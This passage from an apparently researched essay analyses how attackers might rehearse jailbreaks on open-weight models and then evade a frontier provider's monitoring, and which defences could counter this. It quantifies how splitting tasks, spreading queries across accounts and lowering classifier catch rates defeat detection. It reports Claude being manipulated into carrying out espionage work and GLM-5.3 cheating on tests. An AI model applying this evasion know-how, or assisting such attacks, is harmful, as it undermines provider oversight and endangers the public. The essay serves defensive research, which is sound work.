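An attacker who will accept an answer to any request does worst when every request is equally likely to succeed, because any spread in difficulty that gives the same 33 per cent raises the average chance per attempt. An attacker who needs a particular answer, as someone building a weapon probably does, could fail far fewer or far more than 99 times before getting it.

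### What a published success rate counts

A published success rate can be a poor estimate of *s* for other reasons too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison that credited a new jailbreak method with an 89 per cent success rate and the 2023 method of Zou, Wang and colleagues with 31 per cent on the same Llama 2 model. The new method had 392 attempts per request and the older one had one. With 392 attempts, a 1 per cent chance of success on each is enough to succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time.

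Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without using a jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. Some of the requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A high published success rate therefore does not by itself show that an attack is efficient.

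Scoring errors can distort the estimate further. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes recognised) × *α* + (share of failures wrongly passed) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose that a jailbreak works 1 per cent of the time, and that the judge passes 90 per cent of real successes but also 5 per cent of failures. The reported success rate would be about 5.9 per cent. Anyone who used that figure for *s* would expect an average of about 16 failures before the first success, when the true average is 99. False successes distort the estimate most when real ones are rare, as is likely against a well-defended service.

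### A hundred answers or one

After the search comes the use phase. In Greenblatt's example, an attacker sends 100 harmful queries, each with a 5 per cent chance of reaching a human reviewer, and the provider detects 99.4 per cent of such attackers. Rehearsal changes this result only if it also teaches the attacker to write queries that the monitors find less suspicious. If it cuts the catch rate per query to *c*, then

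The remaining 10 per cent is what the provider would get by choosing queries for review at random. The reviewers in the example read 0.1 per cent of all queries, and they would read the same share of harmful queries if the monitors couldn't tell them from ordinary ones.

The next table separates the two ways rehearsal might help an attacker. Its figures are based on the assumptions that searching for a jailbreak on the service would take 99 failed attempts and that each failed attempt or harmful query has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer.

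| Attacker | Detection if 100 answers are needed | Detection if one answer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on the service; monitors catch 5% of queries | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Rehearses and avoids all failures; monitors still catch 5% | 99.4% | 5% |
| Rehearses and also lowers the catch rate to 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Rehearses and also lowers the catch rate to 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Avoiding failed attempts does little for an attacker who needs 100 answers, raising the chance of escaping detection from about one in 27,000 to one in 170. If the attacker also evades the monitors, that chance can rise to nine in ten. In a long project, rehearsal therefore does most of its damage by helping the attacker evade the monitors.

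If one answer is enough, however, most of the evidence would have come from the search for a working jailbreak, so an attacker who only avoids the failed attempts cuts the chance of detection from 99.4 to 5 per cent. Much of the disagreement about rehearsal therefore depends on how many answers a particular harm requires. Monitoring looks robust if, as Greenblatt assumes, the harm takes at least hundreds of queries, but it would look fragile if a more capable model could give the same help in a few answers, even with equally good monitors.

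The table probably overstates the share of attackers the provider would detect, because it treats queries built on the same jailbreak as independent. If monitors caught 5 per cent of the queries built on one jailbreak in ten, and none built on the other nine, the average catch rate would still be 0.5 per cent. But the provider would detect only about 10 per cent of attackers who send 100 queries using a single jailbreak, instead of 39 per cent. No test described so far measured how much rehearsal lowers the catch rate of a real provider's monitors, so the 0.5 and 0.1 per cent figures are still assumptions.

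### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

A person can also make harmful queries less suspicious without using a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests what happens when someone divides a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. Existing test questions were unsuitable because frontier models answered them freely or weak models could already solve them. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. Safety-trained models refused these questions, weak open-weight models usually got them wrong, and strong models that refuse less strictly agreed on the answers.

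GPT-5 gave the correct answer to 1.3 per cent of the biology questions when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and dividing the work into separate pieces raised it to 50.6 per cent. The difference between the two methods was much smaller or absent on models that were easier to jailbreak. These were multiple-choice questions, so some correct answers may have been guesses, and a correct answer falls far short of a usable plan. GPT-5 answered only 48.3 per cent of the separate pieces, so dividing the work would leave refusals in the provider's logs, though not necessarily flags.

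The researchers first gave individual prompts to Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, both as released and after training it on examples of the attacks. They measured how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A provider needs to know how many harmful prompts a classifier would catch while wrongly flagging very few harmless ones, and this can't be read directly from that measure. The last two columns of the table give a rough estimate, assuming that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, that the provider flags 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, and that each prompt is an independent draw.

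| Classifier | Type of prompt | Measured ranking score | Implied catch rate per prompt | Implied detection over 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 1.1% | 65% |
| As released | Divided work | 0.60 | 0.3% | 27% |
| Trained on examples | Jailbreaks | 0.89 | 8.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Trained on examples | Divided work | 0.76 | 1.8% | 84% |

On these assumptions, dividing the work cuts the catch rate by a factor of about three to five, less than the tenfold cut in the calculation above. The classifier was small, and frontier providers may have much better ones. The harmless prompts in the test also came from biology questions, so harmful prompts would probably stand out more against ordinary traffic.

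Brown and colleagues then tested a defence that follows each user over time, a form of batch-level monitoring. It selects up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history of 10 to 400 and asks a model to judge them together. The ranking score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard. The smaller gain suggests that combining evidence from many queries may help less than the independence formula implies. False alarms became much more common when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic.

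Misuse on real services shows a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Claude refused nine in ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer spread the work over smaller, later sessions. The same person used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, which undermines the benchmark's assumption that the provider can trace every query to one user. Conversely, Anthropic investigated one reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using.

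If a provider catches 5 per cent of harmful queries, and an attacker spreads 100 of them evenly over ten accounts, the provider would still detect at least one account 99.4 per cent of the time. But it would catch only about four of the ten on average, and the attacker could continue with the rest unless the provider linked the accounts.

### Detection after the safeguards had failed

The clearest documented case of a provider noticing the use phase is a 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security testing and gave it tasks that each looked acceptable in isolation. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations.

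Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign in mid-September because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. In the ten days after detection, the company investigated how far the operation extended and banned accounts as it found them. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

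The attackers would have left the same trail if they had prepared the jailbreak in private, because they needed Claude to do so much work. This supports the view that rehearsal does not hide a long period of use. However, the group had already broken into a handful of its targets, so detection only limited the harm. An attacker who wanted advice rather than automated work would have sent far fewer requests.

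A failed attempt can give investigators a useful lead, as a case from May 2026 shows. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier had also blocked every related exchange found in the company's first review, but the content and a link to a military research institute worried staff enough to investigate further. They found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

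If the request had got through the classifier, Anthropic might not have started this investigation. Rehearsal could remove this kind of trace. Bans can also be short-lived. In this case, the platform's operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks.

Other traces have little to do with what a person asks. The same report describes a researcher who used Claude to design molecules based on venom toxins. The biological classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because the work concerned new compounds with possible medical uses, not known weapons. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. For the reseller with more than a dozen customers, Anthropic traced logins to internet connections that a previously banned group of accounts had also used. A better jailbreak doesn't hide such connections, though a careful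 attacker could disguise them in other ways.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations, and used the results to update its classifiers. Some of these users may have failed repeatedly before the company noticed them, so the total doesn't measure how well Anthropic detects people who arrive with a working jailbreak.

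### Searching old logs

A successful jailbreak also leaves its own text as a trace. A provider that keeps conversations has a copy of the prompt that defeated its safeguards, even if nothing flagged it at the time. The provider may not recognise the prompt until later, when a tester reports the same weakness, another user is caught with a similar prompt, or somebody publishes the technique.

The provider can then search its stored conversations for the same wording. If attackers are likely to have changed the wording, it can train a classifier on the known examples and run it over the logs. When there is a match, staff can review the account's other conversations to see what else the person asked, look for related accounts, and decide whether to ban the user or contact the authorities. Universal jailbreaks are especially vulnerable to these searches because the feature that makes them reusable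 may appear in every conversation where the attacker used them.

The search changes the earlier calculation because its success depends much less on the length of the use phase. Suppose that monitors catch only 0.1 per cent of harmful queries as they are sent, but that the provider has a 30 per cent chance of learning about the jailbreak while it still has the logs. If its search then finds every use, the chance of detection rises from 10 to 37 per cent for an attacker who sent 100 queries, and from 0.1 to 30 per cent for one who needed a single answer. The discovery may come too late to stop the second attacker from using the answer, but it could still identify someone whose project will take months.

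Rehearsal probably lowers that 30 per cent. An attacker who develops a jailbreak alone and seldom uses it gives the provider few chances to learn about it. Failed versions that stay on a private machine can't help anyone recognise the final one. In contrast, Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would extract its reasoning. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Investigators searching back from a campaign like this could find thousands of earlier failures, which would help in designing a defence.

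There is some evidence that providers search past activity on a large scale. Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use. But this search started from the institutions, not from a known jailbreak, so it is weak evidence of how many uses of a rehearsed prompt a provider would find.

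The method also fails for business customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their conversations, so there is nothing to search. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a service with this arrangement to hide its traffic, and after the bans its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

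## Whether attackers rehearse, and whether they need the frontier model

The dispute over rehearsal matters only if attackers want help from a monitored service. If an open-weight model is good enough for the harmful work, an attacker could use it instead, with no account to lose and no provider watching.

### Doing the harmful work on an open model

Safeguards are a small obstacle on a model the attacker controls. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should treat every such model as "the most dangerous possible version of that model", because users can train the safeguards away.

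The best current evidence concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, then tested the model and got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers altered the weights, the refusal rate fell to 6 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

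GLM-5.3 also did almost as well on one difficult test as Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. So for this kind of work, anyone with enough hardware could download a model nearly as good as one that Anthropic's ordinary customers couldn't use.

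Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a rival's open model, but others also found GLM-5.3 capable. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used the model to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

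It is less clear how much harm has followed. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October made him nervous about this argument, but he largely stood by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. The number of disclosures also doesn't show which models people used to find the flaws, or how many of those people were attackers.

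### How far behind open models are

An attacker has a reason to risk using the frontier model if the task is beyond what open models can do. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the gap in general capability between open and closed models for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index that combines results from many tests. They found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

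The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When closed models are improving quickly, a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, although they came out within three days of each other.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. One of the open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again.

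The gap was larger on longer tasks. On 70 short exercises, the other model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of this kind.

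Other measurements give a similar range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 hacking tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the general capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and later compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on both general and cyber tasks (CAISI, 2026). The most recent figure is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which scored GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

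| Source | Published in 2026 | Open models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | April | Open models in general | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
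| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. But closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April, and AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would do the same.

The institute also warned against inferring anything about other capabilities from its cyber figures. This matters most for biology, which was Greenblatt's main example and which none of these measurements covers separately. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found, for example, that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

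### When the frontier model is worth the risk

If open models stay about half a year behind frontier models, a patient attacker can eventually do on an open model what only a frontier model can do today. Waiting avoids both the jailbreak and the provider's monitoring, so it is an alternative to rehearsal. How much the delay matters depends on what the attacker wants to do.

In cybersecurity, attackers who wait give defenders time to fix the flaws a new model can find. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An attacker who gets the same ability six months later may find many of the easiest vulnerabilities already fixed. This gives some attackers a reason to risk using a monitored service rather than wait.

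Biology is probably different, because human vulnerability to disease isn't routinely patched the way software flaws are. If an open model can eventually provide the necessary help, someone with a long-term plan may lose little by waiting for it. This assumes that open models will become capable enough and that countermeasures such as vaccines won't improve much in the meantime.

There may also be relatively few questions for which an attacker needs the frontier model and has to jailbreak it. Brown and colleagues looked for questions that safety-trained models refused and weak open models usually got wrong, and they kept only a small fraction of their candidates. But they had other requirements too, and a project's success could depend on a few difficult questions.

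An attacker might therefore do most of the work on an open model and use the frontier service only for the rest. If an open model could handle 90 of the 100 harmful queries in Greenblatt's example, the chance of detection would fall from 99.4 to 40 per cent. If rehearsal also cut the catch rate per query to 0.5 per cent, the chance of detection would fall to about 5 per cent. Better open models can make rehearsal more dangerous by shortening the use phase, although they also mean fewer people need a frontier model.

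### How known attackers get access to models

In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (2026), Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer surveys the methods attackers use. Some go to underground forums and buy products sold as unfiltered models. These are either modified open-weight models or jailbroken versions of commercial services, and Fishbein considers them well below the frontier. Others use free accounts, pay a reseller in cryptocurrency, look for leaked access keys, or take over servers where someone else is running a model.

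Leaked keys were a poor source of access. The researchers extracted 647 from files submitted for malware analysis, and about 99.5 per cent no longer worked. Unprotected servers were much more useful. In a scan of roughly 4,500 machines, the researchers found open servers for every type of software they examined. Some gave access to commercial models through the owner's account, so a provider that flagged the requests might ban the owner instead of the attacker.

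Fishbein also lists five malware programs that consult a language model while they run:

| Program | Model | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Access key written into the program |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | Access key written into the program |
| LameHug | Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model | Hugging Face's hosted service |
| QUIETVAULT | Not named | AI tools already on the victim's computer |
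| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model | Runs on the infected computer |

Of the five programs, only PROMPTLOCK used a local model, and it was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. The others don't fit the claim that attackers have moved to private models. But none of the named models was at the frontier when Fishbein wrote, so these programs don't show that attackers needed the best models either. Five programs are a small sample, and having malware query a model during an attack is only one way to use AI for crime.

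Anthropic's own cases show that some attackers use frontier services despite the monitoring. The 2025 espionage group and the Iranian malware developer would probably not have used Claude so heavily if they had found an equally good private alternative.

Neither Fishbein's survey nor the Anthropic reports described earlier document an attacker who developed a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then used it on a frontier service. The closest case is the AI lab that tested ways to extract Claude's reasoning before a larger campaign, but it tested them on the service itself.

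Easy access to new accounts may be one reason. Fishbein writes that abuse detection will eventually shut down a reseller's account, but that the account is cheap to replace. Rehearsal therefore does little for someone who can easily buy another account. It would help much more if providers could reliably recognise the same person behind each new account.

### Why the lack of reported cases is weak evidence

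A provider sees only the prompts that reach its service. If an account's first harmful request succeeds, the attacker may have rehearsed, copied a public jailbreak, bought one or been lucky. Police might find any earlier attempts on a suspect's computer, but most bans don't lead to a search.

The attackers whom providers catch are also not a representative sample. Suppose that 20 per cent of attackers rehearse, and that a provider catches half of those who don't but only 5 per cent of those who do. Only 2.4 per cent of the attackers it catches would then have rehearsed. That would be about 20 of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over a year. If investigators recognised rehearsal in one in ten of those cases, they would identify two, and the company might not publish either.

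These numbers are invented, but they show how rehearsal could be fairly common among attackers yet almost absent from public reports. The lack of cases is still some evidence that less careful attackers don't routinely rehearse, since investigators would have had more chances to notice it, but it is very little evidence about careful attackers.

### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

Attackers may also be holding back jailbreaks that already work. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for a provider to discover, while saving it for a more capable model could make it more useful. If attackers are holding back, the essay concludes, the attacks seen today may make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

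The essay makes the trade-off precise with a simple model. Let *h* be the number of months in which a jailbreak has a 50 per cent chance of ceasing to work, and let *τ* be the number of months in which models double in capability. If the value of misuse rises by one unit with each doubling, the expected value of using the jailbreak after Δ months is

2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Waiting raises the expected value only if *h* is more than about 0.69 times *τ*. The essay uses a doubling time of roughly 4.3 months, based on measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, so the threshold is about three months.

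The argument depends on attackers planning ahead and on providers improving their safeguards after discovering an attack. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no data on real attackers. For comparison, the essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws last a median of about five years. Jailbreaks may not last nearly as long, because providers replace whole models and classifiers several times a year, often without knowing which attacks the change will stop.

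Even when waiting is better under the model, the benefit can be small. With a half-life of six months, the best delay raises the expected value by only about 22 per cent and leaves a 40 per cent chance that the jailbreak no longer works, so a cautious attacker might well prefer to use it immediately. The essay also acknowledges that the value of misuse could grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

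Open-weight models weaken the argument further. The essay counts everything the attacker can do with the frontier model as the value of the jailbreak, but an attacker who could do much of it on an open model gains only the difference. If open models stay a constant *L* months behind, that difference is *L*/*τ* in the essay's model, however long the attacker waits. A saved jailbreak would then become less likely to work over time without becoming more valuable. Waiting makes more sense for a task that no current model can do, because the first frontier model able to do it would offer something that open models do not yet provide.

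Private rehearsal would help someone keep such a jailbreak secret, but to check that it still worked after an update, they would have to test it on the service, where the provider might discover it.

### Who might rehearse

Rehearsal needs less computing power than doing the harmful work on the best open model. Running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount, according to Tom's Hardware. The surrogates whose attacks transferred best to frontier models in the earlier tests had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack took 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Someone with modest equipment could therefore rehearse even if they couldn't run the strongest open models privately.

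The gap between local and frontier models is also wider for an attacker limited to consumer hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on such hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. This attacker may be up to a year behind, and so has more to gain from a frontier service than one who can run the largest open models.

Skill is a more serious limit. A novice who wants help with a fraud or a simple piece of malware is unlikely to build a surrogate and judge whether its results will transfer, because buying a filter-free product or copying a public jailbreak is easier. But a seller with the necessary skills could rehearse once and use the resulting jailbreak to serve many customers, although heavy use would give the provider more chances to find it.

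Experienced criminal groups could probably rehearse, but often have little reason to. They want quick returns, can replace accounts and may find an open model good enough for most of their work. State-backed groups have the skill, equipment and time, and may want to use a frontier model's advantage before defenders can respond. They might plausibly rehearse, although the 2025 espionage group got past Claude's safeguards with simpler methods.

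When an attacker needs only a few answers to cause harm, the most worrying attacker might be a patient individual who understands machine learning but lacks expertise in biology or another dangerous field. That person could rehearse at low cost, would need to send few queries and might have no other quick way to acquire the missing knowledge. Few people combine these abilities and intentions, and someone who did might still wait for a better open model.

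## What defenders can do about attacks developed out of their sight

A provider can't see or prevent private rehearsal, because anyone can already download the models an attacker would practise on. It can still make jailbreaks that work on those models less likely to work on its own service, fix weaknesses sooner, and limit what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. These measures supplement batch-level monitoring, which covers the queries an attacker still has to send to the service.

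### Safeguards unlike the public ones

Jailbreaks transfer more easily between similar systems, so a provider benefits if its safeguards differ from anything an attacker can download. McKenzie and colleagues recommend training classifiers on private data or building them from a base model the company has never released. They also advise against making a deployed classifier, or a closely related one, available as open weights or through a moderation service, which is a separate filter that customers can send text to. An attacker could practise on the weights or the service. The provider would have records of the service's use, but they would be hard to interpret because ordinary customers also send it harmful text.

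McKenzie and colleagues did not test these recommendations, and their experiment supports them only indirectly. Their attack worked less than half as often when they developed it on a surrogate with different classifiers, but the two versions of the attack also differed in other ways, and a third of the requests still yielded harmful answers. A classifier can also become less distinct over time if outsiders train copies on its decisions.

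A private classifier can still be a weak one. In the same tests, an ordinary Gemma 2 model given written instructions and examples resisted attacks better than ShieldGemma, a specialised safety classifier built from the same base model. A company that trained on poor private data could end up with a classifier that is easier to fool, even if it is harder for attackers to copy.

The evaluation of one template on 23 models shows how little a public model can reveal about a company's hosted service. The template almost always worked on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's newer closed model, blocked 114 of the 179 requests with reasoning at its lowest setting and all 179 with reasoning set to high. The researcher suspected that Meta was monitoring the model's written reasoning, and practising on Llama 4 Maverick would not have revealed such a monitor.

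Providers can also reveal less when an attack fails. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. They suggest making all refusals look alike and running every query through every component, so that response times don't reveal which one blocked it. An attacker whose prepared jailbreak failed would then not know which part of the surrogate to improve. But the provider would pay for extra computing, and honest users would find it harder to learn why they were refused.

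Secrecy about safeguards does more harm to outside research. McKenzie and colleagues built an open set of safeguards, inspired by Anthropic's proprietary one, so that others could study it. Without open classifiers, independent researchers would find it harder to discover general weaknesses or check companies' claims. Smaller developers would lose more, since few can afford to train their own base model, and many would have no classifier at all if nobody published one.

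A reasonable compromise would be for large companies to keep publishing classifiers but deploy ones built from different data and a different base model. A smaller developer could train a public classifier further on private examples. This is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but the result would probably be more similar to the classifier an attacker can download.

### Letting defenders rehearse first

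Defenders can use the same open models as attackers. A provider could develop jailbreaks on them, replay the jailbreaks on its own service, and train its classifiers on those that get through, much as *PubDef* did for image classifiers. It should reserve the attacks from some of the models for testing, to check that the training helps against attacks the classifiers haven't seen. It would also need to repeat the work whenever its safeguards changed substantially.

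The provider has some advantages in this exercise. It can read its classifiers' exact scores, so it learns from attacks that nearly succeed, and it can exempt its test accounts from bans.

*CoFiBreak* reports a single-attempt success rate of 13.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that every attempt with a prepared jailbreak has this chance of working, and that training on the provider's own rehearsals blocks 80 per cent of the attempts that would have worked (an invented figure). The chance per attempt would then fall to 2.6 per cent. If the provider closes an account after the tenth failure, the share of attackers banned before any success would rise from 24 to 77 per cent.

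There seems to be no public test of this whole cycle on a frontier chat service. FAR.AI covered part of it in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, sending several hundred thousand prompts to deployed models, but it did not train any safeguards on the results. The number of universal jailbreaks it found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that some companies could find many weaknesses this way before attackers do.

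Government testers already do similar work with some developers. Davies described finding and reporting attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, then working with the companies to fix the vulnerabilities. He said that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a provider can't expect one round of training to stay effective.

Training on more attacks can also make a classifier block harmless requests more often, particularly those from biologists and security researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's. Providers have to anticipate many jailbreaks, because an attacker can succeed with any one they missed.

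### Screening prompts with small draft models

If jailbreaks that work on a large model often transfer to small ones, a defender can also try each incoming prompt on a tiny model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, tests this idea. In its main set-up, a "draft model" with about 125 million parameters writes 20 trial answers to each prompt. An existing safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then judges each answer alongside the prompt. If it rates at least four of the 20 answers unsafe (more than 15 per cent), the system refuses the prompt without running the main model.

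The method doesn't need a jailbreak to transfer every time. Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are good evidence of an attack. The drafts can be badly written, because the user never sees them.

Screening reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4 per cent compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, and by an average of 17.4 per cent compared with the same classifier also reading the main model's finished answer. The second figure varied so much between tests that screening probably did worse in some of them. It is unclear from the paper whether the reductions are relative or in percentage points. Screening was also much faster, rejecting jailbreaks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the classifier that waited for the full answer took over 334 seconds on one of the three main models.

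The 32.4 per cent average combines two very different results. Screening cut misses by 57 per cent for the 2023 method of Zou, Wang and colleagues, but by only 7.7 per cent for another automated attack, whose prompts rarely worked on the small models. On one main model, Llama Guard 2 alone missed 28.4 per cent of the second attack's prompts. A 7.7 per cent cut would lower that to 26.2 per cent if the figure is relative, or to 20.7 per cent if it is in percentage points. The 2023 method rarely transfers to newer commercial models, so the larger reduction is of little use to a frontier provider.

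The researchers also developed the attacks on the main models they were protecting, not on a surrogate. All three were open models that are now several generations old. A jailbreak chosen because it works on several models might be more likely to affect a draft model too, and so be easier to catch, but the paper didn't test this.

The system accepted 98 per cent of harmless prompts, about the same as Llama Guard 2 without the drafts. It wrongly refused the other 2 per cent, a rate of 20,000 per million, while Anthropic's latest design refused about 500 per million requests of ordinary traffic. The true error rate may be higher, because an appendix reports 95 per cent accuracy at a threshold of 20 per cent, which should refuse fewer harmless prompts than the 15 per cent threshold in the main test.

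An attacker who knew which draft model a provider used could add it to the surrogate and look for a jailbreak that affects only the main model. The paper argues that this would be difficult because the two models split text differently, but it reports no test of this claim. A provider that adopted screening would do better to keep its draft model private.

### Fast fixes and shared reports

A rehearsed jailbreak may appear on the service only a few times before it does harm, so the provider must be able to act on very few examples. A fix that recognised only the original wording would do little, because the attacker could privately develop another version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few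 examples. They don't give figures for how well these methods work or how many harmless requests the methods block.

The provider also has to find out about the jailbreak, and outside researchers often struggle to report one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must apply to join a reward programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks elsewhere without its consent. The companies judge the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules.

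Google relies mainly on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could report a particular bad answer but not describe a method of attack. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Researchers may also be afraid to report what they find, because testing for dangerous answers can break a company's rules. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already called for protections for researchers and a shared system for reports.

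The history of the template tested on 23 models suggests that reporting helps, but unevenly. Some companies fixed the weakness, while others released new models that still had it.

Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why the channel's rules are looser than those for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they aren't neutral, but readers can check the terms they quote from named programmes.

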